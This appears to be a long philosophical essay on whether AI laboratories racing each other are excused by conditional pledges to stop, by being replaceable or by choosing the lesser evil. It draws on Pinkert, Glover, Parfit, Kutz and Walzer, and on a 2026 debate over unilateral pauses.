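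Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, tests such group judgements on a case close to that of two laboratories. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 workers, and a fishing community of 100 people lives downstream. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to a cleaner process, her competitor will put her out of business and the fish will die anyway. If both switch, both factories survive and so does the fishing. The number of people who keep their livelihoods is therefore:

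| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann produces cleanly** | 300 | 100 |
| **Ann pollutes** | 100 | 200 |

Ann and Ben both pollute, and each would do so even if the other switched. Each knows this about the other. According to act consequentialism, the view that one should do whatever has the best consequences, neither does anything wrong, because the only effect of either switching alone would have been to put another 100 people out of work.

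Pinkert objects that if only the pair is at fault, no one could reproach Ann or Ben for anything. But if the pair's fault passes to its members, too many people are at fault. Suppose Ann would gladly switch if Ben did, but Ben never will. Ann would then be at fault for belonging to a group that acts wrongly, even though she can do nothing about it. To get the right answer, the fault has to pass to Ben but not to Ann, and the difference between them is that she was willing to switch. Pinkert also doubts that just any collection of people can have duties as a group. That doubt is reasonable for a Californian company and a Chinese one that have never agreed to do anything together.

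In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) argues that the fault lies in how people decide. He wanted a moral theory to be adaptable, meaning that the people who follow it, however many they are, produce the best results they can together, given how everyone else behaves. Act utilitarianism, the version of act consequentialism he discusses, isn't adaptable, since Ann and Ben can both satisfy it while ruining the fishing. Regan proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells people which act to do. His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, therefore prescribes a procedure. Each person should first identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate, and then do his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it is doing.

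A post called *Co-operative Utilitarianism* illustrates this with Regan's characters Whiff and Poof, who do best if both push a button and worst if only one does. Poof isn't interested in cooperating and doesn't push. Whiff should find this out and then not push either. On Regan's theory, Poof is the one at fault, even though not pushing is the best choice for either of them if the other doesn't push.

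Regan's rule requires more than many conditional pledges do. People must cooperate "with whoever else is co-operating", without waiting for unanimity. If three laboratories out of five are willing to slow down, those three should work out what they can best do together while the other two race. They might find that they can slow down only as much as their lead allows, as Amodei proposed in September for laboratories in democracies, or even that they should all continue. But a developer that does nothing until the last rival agrees hasn't followed the rule.

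Roy Harrod's earlier suggestion of this kind was criticized as circular or self-contradictory. For example, when two laboratories each say they will cooperate if the other is a cooperator, neither can classify the other until it has classified itself. Regan spent two chapters showing that the idea is neither circular nor self-contradictory. Pinkert points out that, in practice, nobody can complete the first step just by thinking about it. They have to approach the others, propose a plan and ask whether they would take part.

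Pinkert's own solution keeps act consequentialism's verdict on what Ann and Ben did, but adds a requirement about what sort of agents they are. A person ought to do what is best in the actual situation, and also be someone who would do what is best whatever the others did. Ann acts rightly by polluting, given that Ben is polluting. But she would pollute even if he stopped, even though switching would then save the fishing community without any loss of jobs. Neither of them cares enough about other people's livelihoods, which Pinkert calls a failure of virtue.

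Pinkert argues that somebody always falls short of this double requirement. Suppose Ann and Ben know all the relevant facts but miss the best outcome available to them. At least one of them, say Ann, must have passed up an action that belonged to a best combination of actions. If that action would have led to a better result, she acted wrongly. If it wouldn't have, this can only be because Ben would have failed to complete the combination, and that is a fault in Ben. Pinkert extends the proof to groups of any size by adding people one at a time.

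When Ann is willing to switch and Ben isn't, Ben not only has a flaw of character but also acts wrongly by polluting. Ann would have switched if he had, so he could have saved the fishing community by switching. Likewise, if a laboratory's rival has sincerely pledged to stop if the laboratory does, the laboratory can't argue that stopping would be futile.

Goodin and Pinkert both excuse a party that is willing to stop, but they disagree about the case in which neither side is willing. Goodin says that neither has an excuse. Pinkert says that both did the right thing but have something wrong with them, though "finding fault" with someone, in his sense, doesn't imply that the person is blameworthy. He still thinks that a laboratory's unwillingness to stop partly explains the disaster, even if its rival was unwilling too.

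### Two laboratories

Suppose that laboratory A has publicly promised to stop if laboratory B does. B has said nothing, and both keep building. Suppose also that a joint stop would be best and that stopping alone would do more harm than good, as the companies maintain. Who has an excuse depends on which of them is sincerely willing to stop, and on what each knows about the other:

| Who is willing | Each knows the other's mind | Each is unsure |
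|---|---|---|
| **Both** | Neither has an excuse, because nobody is unwilling and either could have started a joint stop | Both may have made an honest mistake, which excuses them only if they tried to find out |
| **Only A** | A has an excuse. B has none, since A would have followed it | A keeps its excuse if it had good reason to think B unwilling. B's doubts don't help it, because it would have raced anyway |
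| **Only B** | B has an excuse in spite of its silence. A has none, and its promise is false | B's excuse is weak if it believed A's promise and did nothing about it |
| **Neither** | Goodin excuses neither. Pinkert finds a flaw in both, though neither acts wrongly | Neither gains an excuse, because the doubts make no difference to what either would do |

When both rivals are willing to stop, continuing to race is hardest to defend if each knows the other is willing. It is easiest to understand if they don't know, but whether they are at fault then depends on why they don't. Pinkert distinguishes a case where Ann blamelessly but wrongly believes that Ben won't cooperate from one where she was negligent about finding out. Nobody need be at fault in the first case, but Ann is at fault in the second.

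Doubt can also make racing the right choice for a willing party. Suppose Ann and Ben must decide at the same moment, and Ann thinks there is a probability *p* that Ben will switch to clean production. If she switches, the expected number of livelihoods is 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 + 200*p*. If she pollutes, it is 100*p* + 200(1 − *p*), or 200 − 100*p*. Switching is better only if *p* is above one third, the threshold Pinkert gives. The threshold in the assurance game was one half because the payoffs were different. Two willing owners who each put the chance at 30 per cent will both pollute. Even if Ben is willing to switch, *p* may be low because he has his own doubts about Ann.

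The threshold is much lower when there are more bystanders. If the fishing community had 1,000 members instead of 100, a joint switch would preserve 1,200 livelihoods, and Ann should switch if the chance that Ben will do so is more than one in twelve. A developer that believes its work endangers everyone can't justify continuing just by citing ordinary business uncertainty about a competitor. It can still argue that stopping alone would be catastrophic, which would raise the threshold again, but it has to make that argument.

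Lawford-Smith reaches a similar conclusion about when a poor chance of success releases people from a duty. The usual principle is that you can't have a duty to do the impossible. She also rules out duties to do things that are possible but too unlikely to succeed. On her view, a result is within your reach only if the action most likely to produce it has a good enough chance of doing so, and the chance required is lower when more is at stake. Suppose you have a 40 per cent chance of finishing a marathon if you try. If your colleagues have promised to give $1,000 to charity if you finish, she might require an 80 per cent chance before saying that you must run. If a kidnapper will kill your four closest friends unless you finish, 20 per cent might be enough.

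Lawford-Smith's proposal explains how Amodei can be right both that China is very unlikely to join a global pause and that trying to get one is worthwhile. It also shows that a developer must estimate the chance of agreement after the most promising effort to reach it, which could be considerably higher than the chance if everyone carries on as now.

Laboratories can usually reduce their doubts by talking. Pinkert concedes that two people who must choose simultaneously and can't communicate may not be at fault under his theory. But if they can talk first, they can respond to each other's proposals, and he argues that people who met his standard would agree on the best plan and carry it out. The heads of the American laboratories, who endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another in September, can't plausibly say they have no way to ask one another about a full stop. Talking to Chinese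 laboratories is harder, and talk alone may not produce much confidence in either case. Hobbes thought words were too weak to restrain "ambition, avarice, anger, and other passions" unless somebody could enforce them.

### Willingness that nobody knows about

Laboratory B, which would stop but has never said so, is the hardest case for these theories. If A is determined to race, B's silence has made no difference to the outcome. B would have done its part, so it meets Goodin's condition as he states it. But B is lucky that A was unwilling, because if A had been willing too, the same silence would have kept both of them racing.

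B hasn't done what Hobbes and Regan require. Hobbes says the laws of nature require only a desire and an endeavour, but wishing for peace without trying to get it barely counts as an endeavour. By Regan's standard, B has failed to look for other cooperators and has made itself impossible for them to find.

B satisfies Pinkert's basic requirement by having the right disposition, even if nobody knows about it. Pinkert therefore adds a requirement to make one's willingness known, though he admits that he only stipulates it. His example is an arms dealer whose customer, a rich warlord, will buy the same number of weapons whoever sells them. The dealer could sign a contract not to sell if a given number of other dealers sign one too. More simply, she could refuse to sell, even though the warlord will get his weapons elsewhere, to show the others that she is willing to shut him out. Pinkert allows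 that this duty may give way if the gesture would have serious downsides, such as lost jobs, and the other dealers clearly aren't interested.

That exception might cover a laboratory that declines to send a signal by stopping alone. It would rarely cover one that declines to sign a conditional contract, because signing requires almost no sacrifice until the others have signed. Signing could have some drawbacks, since investors may dislike hearing that the company would agree to stop, and a government may want to keep its bargaining position secret. But those are reasons to choose carefully how to tell a rival that it would stop, and a private message would often be enough.

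Mutual silence resembles the mutual unwillingness of Slice and Patch. If A and B are both willing to stop but neither says so, each gives the other its reason for expecting a race. Each then cites the other's silence as evidence that stopping would have been useless. If Slice and Patch aren't excused by each other's unwillingness, it's hard to see why A and B should be excused by each other's silence, at least when either could easily have spoken.

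A willingness to stop that a laboratory has never shown may also not exist. The head of the laboratory may honestly believe that he would stop, then discover that his board won't let him or that he likes being ahead. Nobody, including him, has tested the belief. Hobbes observes that people usually give up a right by words and actions together, and that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". Saying "we would stop" is therefore weak evidence of willingness, but a laboratory that has neither said it nor done anything to bring about a joint stop has given others no reason to excuse it.

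## If a rival would build it anyway, how much does it matter that you build it?

A laboratory that has no wish to stop can still defend itself by saying that a rival would build the same thing anyway. This defence appeals to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. It depends on what rivals would do if the laboratory stopped, so it is separate from the conditional pledge, in which the laboratory promises to stop if its rivals do. People often confuse the two because both involve a rival that won't stop.

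A laboratory's willingness to stop if its rivals stop is separate from whether they would build the same AI without it. The fifth-best laboratory in a crowded field may be easy to replace and still intend to keep building alone if the other four stopped. A laboratory two years ahead of everyone else may sincerely want a general halt, but it can't claim that somebody else would build its next model within two years anyway.

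### The chemist's excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover observes that if we accept this excuse, it's hard to think of an evil act we couldn't defend in the same way, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or supervise a gas chamber. Yet he also thinks the excuse is very hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

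Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the weaker excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one of the hundred villagers' lunches. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit takes a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like yours together do noticeable harm, you have done a hundredth of it. A laboratory that speeds up the whole field a little is in the same position as the bandits. Votes are different, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, because an election has a sharp threshold and a vote beyond the winning one changes nothing.

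The chemist claims that taking the job makes no difference. Glover doesn't think we can answer this with the familiar question of what would happen if everybody did the same. If we describe the act fully, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, we get the same answer as when we ask about the chemist alone. If we leave out what other people will do, acting on the answer can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might conclude that it ought to disarm, and then be annihilated if no other country did so. AI companies now raise much the same objection to stopping alone.

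Glover thinks side effects offer a more promising reason to refuse. If the chemist takes the job, he gives up the chance to do something more useful, and colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he may do a little to discredit such work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, as when people stop buying a falling currency and so make it fall further. But Glover concedes that side effects won't always be decisive. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects may be right to accept, though it would be different for someone like Bertrand Russell, whose choices people noticed.

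The head of a frontier laboratory is much more like Russell than like the obscure chemist. Investors, recruits and governments would notice if a leading company stopped, and some might act differently. A company that says its stopping would make no difference has to count these effects as well as the model its rival would build.

On blame, Glover distinguishes judging what people do from judging what they are like. We may admire a person who refuses to take part in an evil whatever happens, and still think he chose wrongly. Likewise, we can think badly of a chemist who took the job out of greed, even if nobody was worse off for it.

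### George and the zealous replacement

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, describes a chemist, George, who is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research along "with greater zeal". The colleague wants George to have the job partly because this man alarms him.

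George therefore has a stronger case for accepting than Glover's chemist does, because he could make things better by taking the job. Williams says that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total happiness they produce, must think it obvious that George should accept. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams thinks many of us would doubt that accepting is right at all, because we believe that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". On that view, George's research would be his own work even if he did less of it than his replacement would, while any weapons the replacement developed would be the replacement's work.

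Williams makes a related point about a captain who will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. If Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". The captain has plans of his own, and Jim's refusal only leaves him free to carry them out. A laboratory likewise can't shift responsibility for its models to a rival by showing that the rival would have built them. It may still have a justification for building them, but it has to justify that decision as its own.

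Both philosophers set aside the influence of example, partly because the people in their cases are obscure. Williams thinks people tend to believe they may do whatever someone else has actually done, but he doesn't think George is in a public enough position for this to matter. A company whose every release makes the news is public enough for its example to matter.

### Two men shoot at once

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither X nor Y makes him worse off, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.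 He specifies the smallest group to exclude uninvolved people such as Fred Astaire, since he would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

If each of two laboratories would build a catastrophic system whatever the other did, both would have to stop to prevent the catastrophe. On this account, both act wrongly, and neither can defend itself by pointing out that the other alone would have caused the catastrophe.

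The answer changes if one of them would have stopped. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life by doing something that also kills Parfit, at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y does what he ought to do, while X is "the real murderer", because Y wouldn't have killed him if X hadn't poisoned him, which means only X could have prevented his death.

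A laboratory that would stop if its rival did might claim to be in Y's position, since the rival could have prevented the disaster by stopping and the laboratory could not. This argument relies on both the laboratory's willingness to stop and its replaceability. But Y also saves a life, leaves the victim no worse off, and had no part in X's decision to use poison, whereas a laboratory may be one of the reasons its rival is racing.

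In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew part of this view. He still thought that X and Y together act wrongly, but no longer that each acts wrongly in the objective sense, which concerns what people ought to do if they know all the relevant facts. He argued that only individuals can be blamed, and that blame depends on what they had reason to believe and what they were trying to do. Suppose each man wanted to kill their victim and didn't know about the other. Then it would not be unjust to punish each as severely as a successful murderer, because it was only luck that his shot made no difference.

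Suppose instead that each man shot only because he believed the other was about to shoot. This is closer to how AI companies describe their race. If the men had agreed in advance to shoot, Parfit says, each was wrong to agree, because agreeing made the other more likely to shoot. If they hadn't agreed and each was certain the other would shoot, their motives matter. They may have been obeying orders or trying to shield each other from responsibility, and Parfit thinks such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. On this view, a laboratory that builds only because others do is less blameworthy than one that would build regardless, but it still needs a good reason for joining in.

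Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can matter even if it makes no difference to whether an outcome happens, because it can still help to bring that outcome about. *What Is the Point of Helping?* applies her view to a case of Parfit's, in which many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for a crowd of thirsty, wounded men. One pint gives each man at most an extra drop, but pouring it in could still help. Nefsky adds that some contributions are superfluous and don't help. A pint poured into an already full cart would be an example.

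If the same is true of harms, a laboratory that calls itself replaceable is claiming that the cart is full. That would be so if its rivals were certain to build the same dangerous system just as soon. As long as this is in doubt, the laboratory may be helping to bring about a catastrophe, even if its help later proves unnecessary. Philosophers dispute Nefsky's account, and Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that it fails Nefsky's own tests for a solution. Even if Nefsky is right, her account gives a reason not to contribute but doesn't establish how much blame contributors deserve. Whether people can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without them is a further question.

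### How much difference one laboratory makes

A laboratory is rarely sure what its rival would do, so it has to work with probabilities. Let *r*₁ be the risk of catastrophe if you and your rival both continue, *r*₂ the risk if only the rival continues, and *q* the chance that your stopping makes the rival stop too. Assume for simplicity that there is no risk if both stop. If you continue, the risk is *r*₁. If you stop, it is (1 − *q*) × *r*₂, because the rival may or may not follow. So by continuing you add

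*r*₁ − (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

to the risk, and if the result is negative you reduce it.

Suppose that *r*₁ is 20 per cent and *r*₂ is 22 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones. In this case, a careful company makes the world two percentage points safer than it would be if the rival were the only one building.

| Chance that the rival follows you (*q*) | Risk if you stop | Risk if you continue | Effect of continuing |
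|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 20% | Lowers risk by 2 points |
| 5% | 20.9% | 20% | Lowers risk by 0.9 points |
| About 9% | 20% | 20% | None |
| 15% | 18.7% | 20% | Raises risk by 1.3 points |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | Raises risk by 9 points |

The break-even value of *q* is 1 − *r*₁/*r*₂, which is about 9 per cent here. A company that is only slightly safer than its rival should therefore stop even if it is 85 per cent sure that the rival will carry on. If the company's presence halved the risk, from 40 per cent to 20, stopping would be safer only if there were a more than 50 per cent chance that the rival would stop too.

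Parfit illustrates the difference between these cases by picturing people on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. If stopping alone changes nothing, they are in a flat valley. They can safely set off for higher ground, and should if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will come. If stopping alone makes things worse, they are on a low peak and would have to go down first, so they need to know how likely the others are to join them.

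A laboratory that says only that it is replaceable has put itself in the flat valley case. Its *r*₁ and *r*₂ are equal and the break-even value is zero, so any chance of influencing the rival counts in favour of stopping. To justify continuing on grounds of risk, the laboratory has to show that the world would be more dangerous without it.

Your own conditional pledge doesn't appear in the formula, but the rival's pledge strongly affects *q*. If the rival has sincerely promised to stop when you do, *q* is close to one, and by continuing you add nearly the whole 20 per cent.

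The formula is easy to misuse, mainly because a company may estimate *r*₁ by looking at its own safeguards and forget its effect on everyone else:

- **Speeding up the rival.** If competition from you makes the rival hurry, or it learns from your work, the risk with both of you building is higher than your safeguards suggest. Another three points would raise *r*₁ from 20 to 23 per cent, and you would then be adding to the risk even if the rival was certain never to stop.
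- **Time for safety work.** If you stop and the rival carries on more slowly, researchers gain time to make the next systems safe, which lowers *r*₂. But if you are the leader, your stopping may also end useful research and let the rival draw level, leaving neither of you much room to slow down later. That would raise *r*₂.
- **Third parties.** Other companies may keep building after both of you stop. If that left a risk of 10 per cent, the break-even chance in the example would rise from about 9 per cent to about 17.

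A company could include all of these in its estimates. But nobody can observe the quantities it would be estimating, and it would gain commercially from a low *r*₁ and a high *r*₂.

### Does a careful leader make the rest safer?

Amodei claims, in effect, that *r*₁ is lower than *r*₂. In his November essay he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He says that Anthropic's founders thought a company that built carefully could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would have been without the company. Others could adopt its published safety techniques, and the public could oversee AI better with detailed analyses of the risks. Competitors would also copy its good practices to attract staff and customers, in what he calls a "Race to the Top".

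His evidence for this last effect comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If that's right, Anthropic affects its rivals in a way that an ordinary replacement would not. But this account comes from the company's own chief executive, and a rival's interest in a practice doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe has fallen. Anthropic might also be able to keep publishing safety techniques and arguing for better laws after a halt, although it would say that the research requires frontier models.

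Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. The Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, and without that estimate we can't tell whether *r*₁ is lower. The comparison with George is also weaker than it looks, because George would do good by pursuing the research with less zeal than his replacement, whereas a company that wants to lead the industry has to keep pace with its most zealous competitors.

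Governments now dispute how much trailing AI developers depend on the leaders. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

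If the American official is right, the claim that China would build the same systems anyway is much weaker than it sounds, because Chinese companies would build them later without American models to copy. If distillation is only one factor in their progress, the American companies are easier to replace. A company that complains its rivals advance by copying it can't easily claim they would advance just as fast without it. It could argue for restricting access to its models rather than stopping training, and that might well reduce the copying, but it would still spur its rivals on by competing with them.

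Even a rival that would eventually build dangerous AI may take longer without a leader to follow. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would reach a dangerous level of capability a year later if the American laboratories stopped. The American laboratories would then be responsible for that year's difference, even though they are replaceable in the long run. Amodei has said that an extra year or two for safety research would be worth having. He would probably answer that a year is worth less if it ends with an authoritarian state in the lead, since he insists that such states must not build AI first.

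That answer is incompatible with the argument from replaceability. Glover's chemist says it doesn't matter who does the work, but Amodei thinks it matters enormously. He justifies the work by claiming that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. If he believes this on good evidence and turns out to be wrong, he would avoid much of the blame under Parfit's distinction between what is objectively wrong and what deserves blame. A company that had never seriously tried to find out how much it was speeding up its rivals would not have that defense.

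## Is a reluctant developer choosing the lesser evil or taking part in a wrong?

Even if Amodei is right that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, a critic could object that the company is taking part in something nobody should do, whatever its effect on safety. A defender could answer that all the options were bad and Anthropic chose the least bad one. They might disagree about blame even if they agreed about every consequence.

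### Taking part without making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part, and the city would have burned just as thoroughly if any one crew had stayed at home. Kutz rejects the view that people are responsible only for the difference they make, because it would mean that no airman was responsible for the destruction. He holds that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for everything the group does together, however little difference their own part made.

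The intention to do his part in what a group is doing makes someone a participant, even if he doesn't want the result. A navigator who loathes the raid and hopes for fog still intends to bring the plane over the target. By the same reasoning, George, Williams's reluctant chemist, would be taking part in weapons research even if he slowed it down.

A developer who would rather stop is in much the same position as the navigator. Its staff intend to train the next model, whatever they would prefer if their rivals behaved better. Similarly, a getaway driver who says he would go home if the rest of the gang did is still taking part in the crime. Willingness to stop concerns what the developer would do in other circumstances, so it can't change the fact that the developer is taking part now.

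Reluctance may still affect how people should treat the participant. Kutz thinks the right response to a wrongdoer depends partly on who is responding and on what the conduct reveals about the person. On this view, it could be reasonable to be less angry at a navigator who felt anguish while helping to bomb Dresden than at one who enjoyed it, though the people of Dresden might not care about the difference.

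Kutz's account fits a single company better than the industry. The executives, engineers and investors of one laboratory knowingly share a project. Competing laboratories are trying to beat one another, and they look more like drivers who together pollute a city's air. Kutz treats such harms as harder cases because there is no shared plan to join. He gives a clear reason to hold a laboratory's people accountable for their own models and a weaker one to hold them accountable for a rival's.

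The comparison with Dresden is also imperfect because the city burned, whereas the catastrophe AI developers fear may never happen. Today, developers together expose other people to a risk. That could be a wrong in itself, since most of those people never agreed to it. But Kutz's principle only covers who shares in a wrong, so someone can accept it fully and still deny that building AI is wrong.

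### What reluctance changes

Goodin, who argued that mutual unwillingness excuses nobody, later wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) with Chiara Lepora. They hold that people can be complicit in a wrong by knowingly contributing to it, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aims.

One of Lepora and Goodin's main examples is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps, diverted aid and used it to rebuild their forces. The aid workers wanted only to keep refugees alive, but they learned that some of the supplies were going to the militias. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières eventually pulled out, while other agencies stayed. By Kutz's test, the aid workers probably did not take part in the militias' project, since they never intended to join it. Lepora and Goodin think the aid workers were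 complicit to some degree, and they ask how much.

Four of the factors they weigh are set against the case of a reluctant developer here:

| Factor | What it measures | Does reluctance change it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Badness** | How bad the wrong is | No. A catastrophe is just as bad if its builders regretted building |
| **Centrality** | How much the wrong depends on the contribution | Only if the reluctance leads the developer to contribute less |
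| **Shared purpose** | How far the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants | Yes, in the developer's favour |
| **Knowledge** | Whether the contributor knows that it is contributing, and that the thing is wrong | Yes, usually to the developer's disadvantage |

People who cite their own reluctance tend to overlook the last row. A developer who says he would stop if he could has admitted that he understands the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. He deserves credit for candour. But a company whose own safety staff write this can't plead ignorance, as a company that honestly thinks the danger is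 a fantasy could at least try to do. (The second company may be to blame for not having looked into it.)

Reluctance also reduces a developer's responsibility less than one might expect when judged by shared purpose. No laboratory wants a catastrophe, so reluctant and eager developers don't differ on that point. But they may share the aim of building very powerful AI before anyone else does. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a developer who would give up that aim if others did can get credit for it, while one who would merely prefer to pursue it more slowly gets less. Amodei was closer to the second in November, when he called a pause "undesirable".

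Lepora and Goodin also consider how freely a contributor acts. On that criterion, pressure from rivals could reduce a developer's blame, but it would also reduce the blame of any other developer under the same pressure, including one with no wish to stop.

They also distinguish accomplices from principals, the people who commit the wrong. A frontier laboratory is a principal with respect to its own models, so if one of them causes a disaster, the wrong is the laboratory's own and not a contribution to someone else's. It is an accomplice only in what its rivals do, for example when they learn from its research or hurry because of it. Talk of being "caught up in a race" obscures this by suggesting that someone else is responsible for the race.

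### Dirty hands

Lepora and Goodin think complicity always counts against an act but may be outweighed, so an aid agency could be right to stay in the camps. Michael Walzer argues in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) that someone can do the best thing available and still be guilty of a wrong. On that view, the agency could be right to stay and still have something to answer for.

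Walzer imagines a politician who has won office on a promise to end a colonial war. When he goes to the colony's capital to negotiate, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to explode within a day. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician should have given the order, and also that he is guilty and ought to feel it. Others can tell he is a decent man because he feels guilty, whereas an unscrupulous politician would have given the same order without any guilt.

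Walzer's politician has a justification and is still guilty, which challenges the distinction between a justification and an excuse. Many philosophers reject this as a contradiction. They say that if he did what he ought to have done, he did no wrong, and his guilt is at most a useful feeling that will make him hesitate next time. Walzer replies, roughly, that moral rules still hold when we have reason to override them, and that a person who overrides one owes something to those he has wronged.

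A reluctant developer might say that it has dirty hands: it is right to keep building, but it regrets having to and accepts that it is imposing a terrible risk on people who never agreed. This is more honest than claiming innocence, but it demands more than regret. Walzer admired the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill an official for what they take to be a just cause and then accept execution as their punishment. He thought private remorse was a poor substitute for a penalty. A developer who followed their example would have to accept a real penalty or constraint imposed by others, such as strict liability for harm or a regulator with the power to shut it down. Expressing regret in an essay while lobbying against such rules would not meet this standard.

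The comparison also makes the developer look better than it should. Voters elected Walzer's politician, and the bombs threaten people he is supposed to protect. The people a laboratory puts at risk didn't choose it, and the laboratory stands to make a great deal of money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, has written that private companies should never have the power to endanger all of humanity in this way. If he is right, having that power is itself part of the wrong, even if the developer regrets using it.

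### The quarrel over SURA

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute broke out over whether careful companies should stop building regardless of what careless ones do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger on AI risk, argued in *Against SURA* (2026) that they shouldn't. He adapted a scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to sort the possible strategies into two.

Plan A, which he prefers, is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Researchers could use the time to solve alignment or to find ways of making people more intelligent. Plan C is for a world where that fails and the race continues. The leading companies that take alignment seriously, which he calls "alignment-pilled", would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others lasted. They would use that time for alignment research, with help from AI on the brink of superintelligence,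 and then release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before a careless company could beat them to it. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better for such a world.

SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his name for the view he opposes. He defines it as the idea that stopping alone and warning the public is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He attributes three claims to it:

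- **Companies.** An alignment-pilled company must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- **Employees.** Alignment-pilled employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- **Countries.** An alignment-pilled country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to carry on.

Anyone who accepts the first claim thinks a conditional pledge is irrelevant, because the duty to stop doesn't depend on what rivals do. Few critics of the companies hold the claim in quite this form. Irving, who favours a limited pause that ends if nobody follows, calls it a straw man.

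Alexander complains that people are sacrificing Plan C's chances for a tiny improvement in Plan A's, or for none. Decker (2026) sides with him in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize. He argues that a company needs a lead and some market power before it can afford costly precautions. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. Only someone much less worried than the people making the pledges could make that argument.

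Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop, and you need a "damn good reason" to keep going. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Alexander puts it on the people who want companies to stop, who must explain what happens next.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives come from carrying out Plan C well, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that this settles what any particular person or company should do. Even if the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, it may be unclear whether one more company racing, or one more engineer staying, improves the odds of either. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on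 balance, though he isn't sure. He also says he is no deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that building dangerous AI does look wrong in that way.

Anyone who pleads lesser evil is claiming a justification, so the burden of proof is on them. They have to show that the greater evil was really coming, that their act would help prevent it, and that nothing milder would have worked.

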